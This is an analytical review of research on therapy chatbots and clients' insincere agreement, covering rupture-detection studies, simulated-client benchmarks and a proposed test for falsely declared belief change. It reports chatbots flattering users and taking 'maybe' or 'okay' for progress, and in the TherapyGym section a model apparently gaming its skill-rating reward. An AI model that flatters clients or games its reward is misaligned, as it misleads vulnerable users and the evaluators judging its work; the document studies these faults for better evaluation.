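*Clients' Accounts of Resistance in Counselling* (Rennie, 1994) reports on 14 clients, mainly university students, who were seeing experienced counsellors. Straight after a session, each client listened to or watched a recording of it and told an interviewer what they had been thinking at the time. Ten described resisting the counsellor, and all 14 were strongly inclined to defer to the counsellor's authority. They kept much of this from the counsellors.

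Rennie describes three of the clients in detail, under invented names. Jack wanted to talk about himself, but his counsellor wanted to talk about his family. When the counsellor finished by urging him to take responsibility for his life, Jack agreed without conviction because he wanted the session to end. He told the interviewer that he probably wouldn't act on any of it. Audrey hadn't done her homework, which was to write more of her autobiography, so she brought up a dream early on to keep the counsellor from asking about it. She also wanted practical advice about her mother but didn't ask for it, partly because she thought the counsellor might be right to focus on her feelings. Paul found his counsellor's coping strategies too narrow to use. He was reluctant to criticise her because he might lose her goodwill and because he felt he shouldn't make things difficult for someone helping him.

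Of the three, only Jack was merely complying. Audrey doubted her own judgement. Paul dismissed the strategies but took from them the general idea that he could do things differently. A counsellor who realised that all three were holding something back would still have needed to respond to each differently.

Paul also suspected that his counsellor would agree with almost anything he said, and that both of them privately found the conversation silly. A chatbot that validates whatever a client says could easily create the same situation, where neither learns anything from the other's agreement.

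Rennie focused on these three clients because they were the most at odds with their counsellors' approach, and doesn't claim that they are typical. The interviews may also have affected what they remembered. Jack, for instance, partly worked out during the interview that he had come to the session playing a part.

A larger survey, published by Blanchard and Farber in 2016, suggests that this kind of concealment is common. Of 547 adults who had been in therapy, 93% said they had lied to their therapist, and 72.6% said they had lied about the therapy itself. Common lies included pretending to like the therapist's comments and pretending to find therapy effective. Each of these was told by 29% of respondents, according to a blog post by SimplePractice, a company that sells software to therapists. People typically said they wanted to be polite or to avoid upsetting the therapist. The figures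 count people who had ever told such a lie, so they don't show how much of clients' agreement is insincere.

Clients who hide their dissatisfaction also seem to benefit slightly less from therapy. In *Exploring Unsaid Topics in Therapy and Their Correlation with Therapy Effectiveness*, Yan and Seehuus (2025) asked 471 people what they didn't talk about in therapy. Not discussing disappointment with the therapist, intrusive thoughts or self-harm correlated negatively with therapy's effectiveness, at −0.20 to −0.24. Hiding disappointment could make therapy less effective, or ineffective therapy could give clients more disappointment to hide.

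All these studies asked only the clients, so it is harder to say how often therapists notice. Audrey's experienced counsellor did not pursue the homework. In the 2015 study by Kimberley Hara and colleagues, therapists' ratings of resistance agreed only partly with trained coders' ratings, and insincere agreement is presumably harder to spot than open disagreement.

Rennie's main recommendation is that counsellors encourage clients to say what they think of the counsellor's approach, because clients find it hard to challenge someone with more authority. A chatbot could do this with every client, without first detecting which ones are agreeing only out of politeness.

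### Which signs survive in text?

A therapist can look for four main signs that agreement is superficial: the client agrees quickly and in general terms, can't give an example in their own words, says one thing while seeming to feel another, or doesn't do the homework they agreed to. In a text chat, some of these signs are missing and others are weaker.

| Sign | In person | In a text chat |
|---|---|---|
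| Quick, general assent | The therapist hears the speed and the tone | The words remain; the speed remains only if the chatbot receives message times |
| No example in the client's own words | Clear once the therapist asks for one | Survives almost intact |
| Words and feelings don't match | Voice, face or posture contradicts the words | Survives only when the wording or emojis conflict |
| Homework left undone | The therapist asks at the next session | Survives if the chatbot remembers the task and asks |

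Asking for an example is probably the best way to check for superficial agreement in a text conversation. Suppose the therapist suggests that the eleven comments Ruth's manager made on the report show he took it seriously, and Ruth answers, "That makes sense." The therapist could ask what she will tell herself when she next opens the report. If the idea has meant something to her, she might say, "That he wouldn't bother correcting it if he'd given up on me." If she is only being agreeable, she is more likely to say, "Just to think more positively, I suppose."

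The check can give the wrong result for a reticent client who believes the new idea but says little about it, or for an articulate people-pleaser who can produce an example on request. It may work especially badly on simulated clients, because language models easily write plausible examples. To test whether chatbots can detect superficial agreement, a developer would need to instruct the client model to keep its examples vague when the client doesn't believe what it is saying.

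Text still conveys some feeling. In one scenario that Lee and colleagues wrote for their rupture study, a client describes a fight with her sister as hilarious and adds smiling emojis. One expert thought she was avoiding her real feelings. Another pointed out that she might be using the word "funny" sarcastically, and that the text alone couldn't show whether she was.

Homework helps show whether a client's agreement is superficial, because it shows what the client did after agreeing. But a chatbot that starts afresh in every session can't use it, and one that always follows the client's lead would probably have gone on to discuss Audrey's dream with her.

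### Two deferential clients in the rupture study

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues published the most direct test so far. They compared ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 Extended Thinking and Gemini 3 Thinking with 22 mental health experts, some still in training. The team adapted 21 short dialogues between a user and a chatbot from the manual for the 3RS, a rating system for alliance ruptures. Fourteen dialogues contained one type of rupture and seven combined two.

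Each expert read seven of the scenarios, which gave 154 responses in all. For each scenario, they picked one or more of six broad categories of rupture and then a specific marker within each. The models did the same for all 21. The table shows how often their choices matched the research team's labels.

| Who labelled the scenarios | Broad category | Specific marker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 100% |
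| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 95.2% |
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 100% | 90.5% |
| Experts | 73.4% | 55.8% |

Scenarios S5 and S6 featured deferential clients. Deference is the 3RS marker closest to superficial agreement, and it belongs to a broad category called incongruence. The client in S5 was only deferential, while the client in S6 also complained about progress. All three models matched every broad category, so they all detected incongruence in both scenarios. Gemini also matched every specific marker, so it must have labelled both clients deferential.

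This result is encouraging, but two scenarios are weak evidence. A model that recognised only half of all deferential clients would get both right a quarter of the time. S6 is also the easier case, because a client who complains about progress has already revealed some dissatisfaction.

A bigger problem is that every scenario contained a rupture. The prompt instructed the models to identify the type of rupture and didn't include "none" as an option. A model that called every agreeable client deferential would therefore have done well on S5 and S6. Testing whether a model can detect superficial agreement also requires clients who agree sincerely, so that researchers can count false alarms.

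### Why did the models match the labels better than the experts?

Part of the reason is that the scenarios and labels came from the same manual as the models' instructions, which included its definition of each marker. Nine of the 22 experts knew the 3RS only slightly or not at all, and they matched the broad category in 63.5% of their responses, compared with 80.2% for the others. Years of clinical experience made no clear difference. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the test partly measured how well people knew one classification.

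The experts also considered things that weren't in the dialogue, such as the client's tone and usual way of talking. Some said that two labels fitted equally well. A therapist who is unsure can ask another question, but in this test an expert who chose the second-best label was marked wrong.

The models mostly quoted an explicit statement and matched it to a definition. For example, ChatGPT justified one label by saying that the user "explicitly and firmly dismisses" the chatbot's suggestion. This works when a client states the rejection, but superficial agreement is worded like real agreement, so the same method leads to the wrong label. According to the 3RS manual, deference makes it harder for the therapist to know what the patient really thinks, so the most successful deference would leave no explicit cue.

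Ruth could defer by saying, "You're the expert, so I'm sure you're right. I'll do whatever you think is best," or she might just say, "Yes, that makes sense." The first reply is so submissive that a model can match it to the definition of "deferential." Test scenarios need replies like this, because otherwise nobody could say that the label was correct. Real clients can give the second kind of reply, so good results on written scenarios may overstate how well a model would do with real clients, even if the researchers had used many more scenarios.

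### What the models did about the ruptures

Lee and colleagues also asked each model to choose one of the manual's ten strategies for repairing a rupture and to write the chatbot's next message. The experts rated the effectiveness of these messages at an average of 2.99 out of 5. Claude averaged 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88, but the overall difference between the models wasn't statistically significant.

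Experts thought many of the messages were a reasonable first step. They most often complained that the models went from acknowledging the problem to solving it without finding out what the client felt. Some messages also assumed feelings that the client hadn't expressed. These criticisms are partly unfair, since the prompt asked for a one-sentence reply, while the experts described how they would handle the situation over several turns.

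Gemini changed the task or goal in 11 of the 21 scenarios, whereas ChatGPT validated the client's defensive stance in 10 and invited the client to discuss their thoughts or feelings about the therapy in 7. Inviting discussion seems the most promising of these responses for a deferential client, because it gives them permission to disagree. Changing the task is risky because a client who agreed to the first task out of politeness will probably agree to the next one.

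Several experts worried that a chatbot might itself be too agreeable. One thought agreement was useful when the client needed validation, but others said it left the client's thinking unchallenged and could encourage avoidance. If a polite client and a polite chatbot keep agreeing, neither prompts the other to stop.

### RECAP: real clients, but no label for insincere agreement

RECAP avoids the problem of invented scenarios because Li and colleagues built it from real text counselling in China. It consists of two models, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One decides whether a client's message is resistant or collaborative, the other sorts resistant messages into 13 types, and both explain their decisions. They learned from messages that trained annotators labelled, 10,398 of which were resistant.

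The 13 types fall into four groups:

- **Arguing:** challenging what the counsellor says, or discounting the counsellor's ability.
- **Denying:** blaming others, disagreeing, making excuses, minimising the problem, pessimism, reluctance or unwillingness to change.
- **Avoiding:** saying very little, or refusing to discuss a subject.
- **Ignoring:** staying absorbed in one's own story, or changing the subject.

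Superficial agreement isn't one of the resistance types. The two nearest are minimum talk, with the example "Okay...", and reluctance, with the example of a client who understands what to do but needs to think it over. Both are visible in the text, since messages labelled minimum talk were on average a fifth as long as collaborative ones, and a reluctant client openly hesitates. A client who writes, "That's really helpful, I hadn't looked at it like that," without meaning it would count as collaborative.

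Li and colleagues built RECAP to detect resistance and sort it into types. It did well at separating resistance from collaboration, with an F1 score of 91%, and found nearly 90% of the resistant messages. Sorting them into types was harder, with an average F1 of 67%. RECAP scored highest on minimum talk, at 79%, and reached 71% for reluctance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general-purpose models in the comparison, scored about 82% on the first task and 45% on the second. Without examples in the prompt, each of these older models missed more than a third of the resistant messages, mostly by classifying them as cooperative.

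Li and colleagues found that RECAP had trouble with resistance that contained no obvious negation. For example, when a counsellor recommended meditation as a widely accepted way to relieve stress, a client answered, "Maybe only the methods that suit me will work." RECAP often labelled such replies collaborative. Superficial agreement is an extreme case of this kind of resistance.

More training data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. The annotators saw the conversation only up to the message they were labelling, so they had to count convincing agreement as collaboration. Researchers would need evidence from after that message. If Ruth says "that makes sense" and ten minutes later says she is definitely going to be fired, annotators could go back and mark her agreement as doubtful. Better still, researchers could show clients their transcripts afterwards and ask which agreements they had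 meant, much as Rennie did with recordings.

Li and colleagues also ran RECAP on 793 other counselling sessions. It labelled about 17% of client messages resistant, well below ResistClient's rate and close to the share that observers found in CBT sessions. Clients reported slightly weaker alliances in sessions with more resistance (a correlation of −0.22). If some of the messages labelled collaborative were insincere, the true share would be higher, but RECAP can't measure the difference.

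### A chatbot that took "maybe" for yes

Insincere or half-hearted agreement has also turned up in conversations with a real chatbot. *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one behind Patient-Ψ, studied CRBot. This GPT-4 chatbot takes users through cognitive restructuring, the part of CBT in which people test and replace distorted thoughts. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23, none severely distressed, had 95 conversations with it, and four mental health professionals read the logs.

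The professionals thought CRBot followed the steps well and asked good questions about evidence. But one noticed that it treated "maybe" as a yes, when in this professional's experience it is often closer to a no. Another said that clients tend to answer "sure, maybe" when a therapist offers a healthier thought before they are ready. This professional takes that answer as a cue to pause and explore the client's doubts, but CRBot carried on with encouragement or another question.

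CRBot also carried on when a user sent several short, disinterested replies in a row. A professional explained that one short answer means little to a therapist, but a series of them suggests that the person doesn't want to engage. CRBot could presumably have drawn on the earlier messages, but it responded to each one in isolation.

When a user offered hardly any evidence against a distorted thought, CRBot replied, "That's a great example!" A vague answer is one of the few signs of superficial agreement visible in text, but CRBot missed it, and its praise gave the user no reason to think of a better answer. Wang and colleagues found that CRBot seemed to use such praise most when users were least engaged.

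CRBot's questions may have produced some of the agreement. The bot sometimes ended a question with "right?", and one professional warned that anxious people often say yes to that whatever they believe, because they want to please. If a chatbot asks Ruth, "He wouldn't write eleven comments if he wanted you gone, right?", the chatbot learns almost nothing from her yes. "What do you make of all those comments?" would be a better question, because she can't answer it by agreeing.

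Wang and colleagues didn't count how often these mistakes happened, and the professionals couldn't know what a particular user meant by "maybe". Some users may have been undecided, and others may have kept their answers short because they were bored with the study, which paid them $40. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might be better at detecting superficial agreement. The problem with leading questions, however, doesn't depend on that ability.

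### Labelling, noticing and acting

These studies test three abilities. Labelling means reading a finished transcript and naming what the client did. Noticing means spotting the problem during a conversation, without being told there is one, while also trying to follow a treatment plan. Acting means responding in a way that brings out what the client really thinks.

| Ability | What researchers have tested | What is missing for superficial agreement |
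|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Three models on two deferential scenarios (Lee and colleagues); RECAP on real messages (Li and colleagues) | Sincere and insincere agreement in the same test |
| Noticing | Professionals' reading of CRBot's logs | Clients whose real opinion is known, and a count of what the chatbot missed |
| Acting | Single replies to scenarios with a rupture (Lee and colleagues) | Whether the client then says what they think |

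A model that labels ruptures well from a list may still miss them in a live conversation, where it has no list to choose from. The therapist model in ODRA, which checks every client message, comes closest to both detecting resistance and acting on it, but ODRA's clients mostly show their resistance openly.

There is some evidence that a good label helps people respond better. Li and colleagues gave 62 counsellors, most of them fairly inexperienced, 30 short scenarios and asked them to write replies and then revise them. Half the counsellors saw RECAP's label and explanation before revising. Their replies improved greatly (by 1.17 standard deviations), while the others' hardly changed. A developer could try giving the same information to a chatbot. However, the scenarios covered only RECAP's 13 types and some collaborative replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would help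 anyone respond better to insincere agreement.

False alarms would matter more with superficial agreement than with most other kinds of resistance. As an invented example, suppose that ten of every 100 agreements are superficial, and that a chatbot detects eight of them but also wrongly suspects 18 of the 90 sincere ones. Only eight of its 26 alarms would be right. Whenever most agreement is sincere, even a fairly accurate detector will raise many false alarms. A chatbot that responded by telling clients they didn't seem to mean it would insult many who were sincere.

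A gentle question avoids most of that problem. "Which part of that fits least well for you?" is harmless if Ruth really agrees, and makes it easier for her to object if she doesn't. It also suggests a fair way to test a chatbot. A developer could create two versions of Ruth who both say, "Yes, that makes sense," only one of whom believes it. No chatbot could tell them apart at that point. The test would be whether the chatbot asks a question that the two Ruths would answer differently, and uses the answer before deciding that her belief has changed.

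## When does a chatbot wrongly declare a distortion resolved?

A chatbot declares a false resolution when it concludes that a client has given up a distorted belief that the client still holds. This is most likely when the chatbot relies on the client's agreement as evidence, and several common tests reward chatbots for doing that. No study in the machine-learning literature, where most simulated clients appear, seems to have measured how often false resolutions happen.

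### How do therapists know that a belief has changed?

CBT therapists can use four kinds of evidence to judge whether a distortion is resolved: belief ratings, a new thought in the client's own words, behaviour between sessions, and whether the change lasts. Ratings are the quickest. If Ruth was 85% sure at the start of a session that she would lose her job and is 40% sure at the end, the thought has weakened but hasn't gone. There is no generally agreed rating below which a thought counts as resolved. Some therapists also ask how strongly the client believes the new thought, because a client can doubt the old one without having anything to replace it with.

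A polite client can easily lower her rating because she can tell which way the therapist hopes it will move. Putting the new thought into her own words takes more effort. Wang and colleagues point out in their study of CRBot that people are more likely to keep an insight they reached themselves. The therapist can also check the client's wording of the new thought for distortions. If Ruth says, "He liked the analysis, so they could never fire me," she has replaced one overconfident prediction with another.

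Ruth's behaviour between sessions is even better evidence. If she finally opens the report on Tuesday and works through the comments, she is acting like someone who expects to keep her job. Some clients do homework to please the therapist, but that takes more effort than saying a number.

Finally, the change has to last. Ruth may feel calm until her manager's next email, so the therapist needs to ask again after it arrives. Asking later also helps separate the automatic thought from the core belief. A friendly word from the manager could get rid of "I'll be fired" for a week but leave "I am incompetent" untouched, and that belief can produce the next frightening thought.

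A single chat session can supply only the ratings and the new thought, and it may be short even for those. In the 95 conversations Wang and colleagues collected, users wrote an average of 7.6 messages and 94 words per conversation.

Chatbots may also move on before gathering the evidence available in a session. In *Therapy as an NLP Task*, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2026) followed seven trained peer counsellors who spent 18 months prompting language models to deliver CBT and tried them on their own problems. One counsellor complained that it was unclear whether the new thought at the end was helpful. Another said that the model didn't check the new thoughts for distortions and couldn't judge whether the client was ready to move forward. The models were GPT-4 and others of its generation, so newer ones may check more carefully.

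### Rules that end a session

The language model that ends a simulated session often does so when the client agrees. In the ResistClient tests, Liu and colleagues counted explicit acceptance of a suggestion as a reason to stop. Qin and colleagues ended the session if the client was willing to try a suggestion. Yang and colleagues, in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, ended it when the client agreed to a plan of action. All three teams also used other stopping conditions, such as a maximum length.

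These rules affect scores indirectly, by limiting how much of the session raters see. A client who merely agrees meets all three conditions the first time she says "Yes, I'll try that." The transcript then stops before she can contradict herself, so raters see a session that ended well. If researchers also count short sessions as efficient, a chatbot can score well by making an early suggestion to a client who finds it hard to say no.

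Sabour and colleagues, who were assessing the client rather than the therapist, instructed their judge to treat much the same ending as a warning sign. Their list of signs of an artificial client includes resolving core issues or developing an action plan within one session, and progressing neatly from problem to insight to plan. So a session that one team considers complete could lead another to conclude that the client was unrealistic.

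*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) uses a stricter rule. The conversation has three stages, and the counsellor reaches the goal only when the client makes a commitment in the last one, after they have discussed possible next steps. If the counsellor asks for next steps or commitment more than three times during the first two stages, the client becomes unwilling to continue. The same happens later if a score for the client's readiness to change drops to its minimum.

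This discourages rushing, but a people-pleaser could still make the commitment at the right moment without meaning it. A spoken commitment also suits motivational interviewing, which aims at a decision to change behaviour, better than it suits CBT, where the client could commit to a task and still believe the distorted thought.

### Questionnaires that the simulated client completes

Therapy researchers often ask real clients to rate their sessions. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did the same with simulated clients in *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*. In their method, ClientCAST, a language model plays a client talking to a therapist chatbot, then fills in five standard questionnaires that score the session's outcome, the therapeutic alliance, and the client's feelings.

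The outcome score is the average of 16 items. The software divides each answer by the highest possible answer and reverses negative items, so the best score is 1. Some items cover whether the client is clearer about how to change, sees the problem in new ways, and would recommend the counsellor. Another covers whether the therapist seemed highly trained. No item covers how strongly the client still believes the thought that caused the distress.

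Suppose Ruth is 85% sure that she will lose her job, and the session doesn't change this, but she is grateful for the therapist's time. She gives 4 out of 5 on the four items that use that scale, 8 out of 10 on two others, and the equivalent of 6 out of 7 on the remaining ten. Her outcome score is 0.84. A real people-pleaser might answer the same way, so this weakness isn't specific to simulation.

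Simulation adds another problem, because the model completes the questionnaires without any record of what the client thought but didn't say. It receives the client's problem, personality traits and the conversation, so it has to infer Ruth's verdict from a transcript in which she told the therapist she already felt better.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested the method on 213 high-quality and 87 low-quality sessions between people. The outcome and alliance scores clearly separated the two groups, especially when Claude 3 or Llama 3 70B filled in the questionnaires. This is useful evidence that the scores reflect how well the therapist worked. But the quality labels came from the principles of motivational interviewing, so they don't show whether the clients' beliefs had changed.

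One sample session shows how a therapist model can mistake agreement for progress. The client is a young man who has to do community service and doesn't know how many hours he owes. When the therapist suggests that he call his caseworker, he answers "Yeah, okay" and then just "Okay", and the therapist says it senses he is feeling more empowered. Later he says "Yeah, thanks", and the therapist says it can sense his confidence growing.

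He may have been cooperating, since he also suggests keeping a calendar of his hours. But nothing he says supports these claims about his feelings. Wang, Xiao and colleagues had also instructed the client model to reply with a brief "I see" or "okay" when it wasn't the right moment to elaborate. The therapist model may therefore have mistaken a sign of holding back for one of confidence.

Other teams measure the client's mood instead. In *CCD-CBT* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini inferred each client's emotions before the session from the client's cognitive model, then predicted their emotions afterwards from the dialogue. With five of the six chatbots compared, positive emotion rose more in clients with a positive attitude than in clients with a negative one. With the paper's own chatbot, the gains were 5.98 and 2.56 points respectively. Cooperative clients may benefit more, but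 GPT-4o-mini could also have predicted a better mood simply because the client had been agreeable, and the design can't separate these explanations.

*PsychEval* (2026) is closer to what a therapist would want because it covers several sessions and includes a depression inventory. The inventory's items on hopelessness and self-criticism are closer to Ruth's belief than general satisfaction is. But a falling score would mean little if the client's answers depended only on the conversation.

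### Rewards for the therapist's technique

The third approach ignores the client's verdict and grades the therapist. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, use such grades both to test chatbots and to train them. The simulated clients come from Patient-Ψ's cognitive models, which the team expanded from 106 to 13,093. Each session has ten turns, five on each side. A language model then rates the therapist from 0 to 6 on skills from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale and checks for four kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as ignoring a crisis. The reward for a session is:

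reward = sum of (weight × skill rating ÷ 6) − sum of safety penalties

Training with this reward improved Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were rating gave it an average skill score of 0.10 out of 1 before training and 0.60 after. Its average rate of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

The chatbot gets the same reward whether or not Ruth has changed her mind, as long as she says the same words. It may even get a higher reward when she merely agrees than when she openly objects, because she accepts its agenda and doesn't slow it down. The problem is clearest with homework. In one sample, the trained chatbot asks whether the client would be willing to sit with someone for five minutes without talking and notice what comes up. This is a sensible experiment, but the chatbot is rewarded for proposing it, and the session ends before anyone could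 find out whether the client did it.

The rating scale offers some protection. To get a high mark for feedback, the therapist has to check how the client is reacting and adjust to the answer. A therapist who misses what the client communicates indirectly should get a low mark for understanding. So a chatbot could score higher by asking Ruth which part of the new thought fits least well. But if she answers that it all fits, the chatbot has done what the scale requires, even though her belief hasn't changed. The scale's criterion for focus, which *Steering the Compass* (2026) also uses, gives top marks for work on thoughts that offer "considerable promise for progress", whether or not any progress follows.

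Huang and colleagues also left out two of the scale's 11 skills because clinicians disagreed too much about them. These were guided discovery, which means helping clients reach their own conclusions, and the application of CBT techniques, which includes identifying and modifying beliefs. Leaving them out was reasonable, since a chatbot learns little from inconsistent ratings, but these two skills are probably the closest on the scale to changing what a client believes.

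This omission matters more in training than in testing, because training can worsen faults that the reward doesn't penalise. When Huang and colleagues removed the safety penalties, the average violation rate rose from 0.38 before training to 0.43 after it, as judged by a language model. With the penalties, the rate fell to 0.13. The team suggests that the chatbot had learned to game the skill ratings. The reward doesn't penalise false resolutions either, so training could also make them more common, though nobody has checked.

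### A direct test

All three approaches depend on what the client says in the session, or on what a model infers from it. To catch a false resolution, a test needs to know something that isn't in the transcript. A developer could extend the earlier comparison of two Ruths to many clients by storing each one's belief out of the therapist's sight:

1. Give each simulated client a hidden belief strength, such as 85 out of 100.
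2. Choose in advance which clients will change. Their belief falls to 30, say, during the session, while the others stay at 85. If the fall depended on the chatbot's skill, each chatbot would face a different mix of clients.
3. Have every client agree aloud with the new thought, but let the hidden belief shape the answer if the chatbot asks for an example or a plan.
4. At the end, ask the chatbot whether the belief has changed, and allow it to answer that it can't tell.

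The false-resolution rate is the share of unchanged clients whose distortion the chatbot declares resolved. In an invented example, 60 of 100 clients change and 40 agree without changing. The chatbot declares the distortion resolved for 54 of the first group and 30 of the second. Its false-resolution rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and 30 of its 84 declarations, or 36%, are wrong.

The same chatbot could also be tested on a more cooperative set of clients, in which 95 change and five agree without changing. The fractions in the table are averages over many such tests.

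| | Mixed test set | Cooperative test set |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who change | 60 | 95 |
| Clients who only agree | 40 | 5 |
| Changed clients declared resolved | 54 | 85.5 |
| Unchanged clients declared resolved | 30 | 3.75 |
| False-resolution rate | 75% | 75% |
| Share of declarations that are wrong | 36% | 4% |

The chatbot is no better at recognising unchanged clients, but it now looks reliable because it meets so few of them. In general, if u is the share of clients who don't change, f the false-resolution rate, and d the share of changed clients declared resolved, then:

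share of declarations that are wrong = f × u ÷ (f × u + d × (1 − u))

Overall accuracy would be even more misleading. On the cooperative set, this chatbot judges about 87% of clients correctly. A chatbot that declared every client's distortion resolved would judge about 95% correctly, despite a false-resolution rate of 100%.

A set of cooperative simulated clients also includes too few unchanged clients to measure how often a chatbot wrongly declares a distortion resolved. If the chatbot makes this error with four out of five unchanged clients, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 30% to nearly 100%. If it makes the error with 30 out of 40, the range is about 59% to 87%.

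*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest published design. Its simulator, ALLY, records whether the alliance is intact, in minor rupture, in major rupture or under repair. The counsellor model receives only the conversation and has to detect any strain from that. The team could therefore check the model against the recorded state and count its mistakes over 228 sessions. Within two turns, it detected 57 of 59 major ruptures and 95 of 117 minor ones.

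It also raised 29 false alarms in 5,635 turns without a rupture. That is only 0.5% of those turns, but about one false alarm for every five ruptures it detected.

So checking a counsellor against a hidden state is practical, but ALLY, like PatientAct, tracks the relationship and not the client's belief. Chai and colleagues also warn that their simulated clients show strain more clearly than real ones, so the detection rates may not carry over to real counselling or to other simulators. A belief test would have the same weakness if clients whose beliefs hadn't changed showed this too clearly.

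In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, medical researchers Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) measured a related fault by giving five leading models multiple-choice questions with the correct answer removed. On one set of 500 questions, the models still chose an answer 55% to 81% of the time. Instructions that stressed safety reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Exam questions are very different from therapy, but the result suggests that a chatbot in the direct test might seldom choose "can't tell" unless encouraged to.

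### What does it cost to doubt a client who means it?

A chatbot that never declared a belief changed would have a false-resolution rate of zero, so a test also has to count the clients who changed but whom the chatbot misses. In the mixed set above, it missed six of the 60 clients who changed. A more cautious version might declare only 42 of those 60 resolved, along with eight of the 40 who merely agree. Its false-resolution rate would fall from 75% to 20%, but it would miss 18 clients who changed.

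The harm to those 18 clients depends on what the chatbot does next. Suppose Ruth really has come to see the eleven comments as ordinary editing, but the chatbot asks whether she is sure, then asks for another example and a new rating. These questions take up time she could have spent planning how to tackle the report. They also imply that she can't judge her own mind, and since she believes she is incompetent, she may take that as further proof.

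Repeated checking can also produce the insincerity it is meant to detect. In one of ALLY's sessions, a client named Marcus fears that a cinema will ask him to leave because he has come alone. The counsellor keeps asking for his exact thoughts and sensations after he has said they are hard to picture. He later explains, "I started feeling like I had to give you something." Marcus is simulated, but 20 licensed therapists rated a sample of ALLY's ruptures as fairly realistic (3.72 out of 5). A real people-pleaser might well respond to pressure in the same way, inventing an example or a doubt because the questions seem to call for one.

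Chai and colleagues list two standard checks, asking for belief ratings and examining the evidence for a thought, among the moves that can strain the alliance. In their simulator, the effect depends largely on how the counsellor does this. Pressing Marcus for details after he hesitates does harm, but explaining why details might help and letting him choose how much to say does not.

There is little direct evidence from real users about any harm a chatbot does by doubting a client's sincere change of mind. The closest evidence comes from a professional who reviewed CRBot's conversations and noticed it challenging anger that seemed a healthy response to another person's behaviour. CRBot was questioning a feeling rather than a change of mind, but in both cases the client has to defend something that doesn't need correcting.

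Wrongly declaring a belief resolved probably does more harm than asking one unnecessary question. Ruth would leave with the report still unopened, and might conclude that CBT doesn't work for her. If the chatbot stored the belief as resolved, it would start the next session with a false assumption. Asking one open question about her doubts seems worthwhile even when most clients are sincere. A third or fourth question probably isn't, unless the belief is dangerous, such as believing that her family would be better off without her.

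The chatbot also doesn't have to settle the matter in one session. It could accept what Ruth says, record that her own rating fell from 85 to 40, and ask next time whether she has opened the report.
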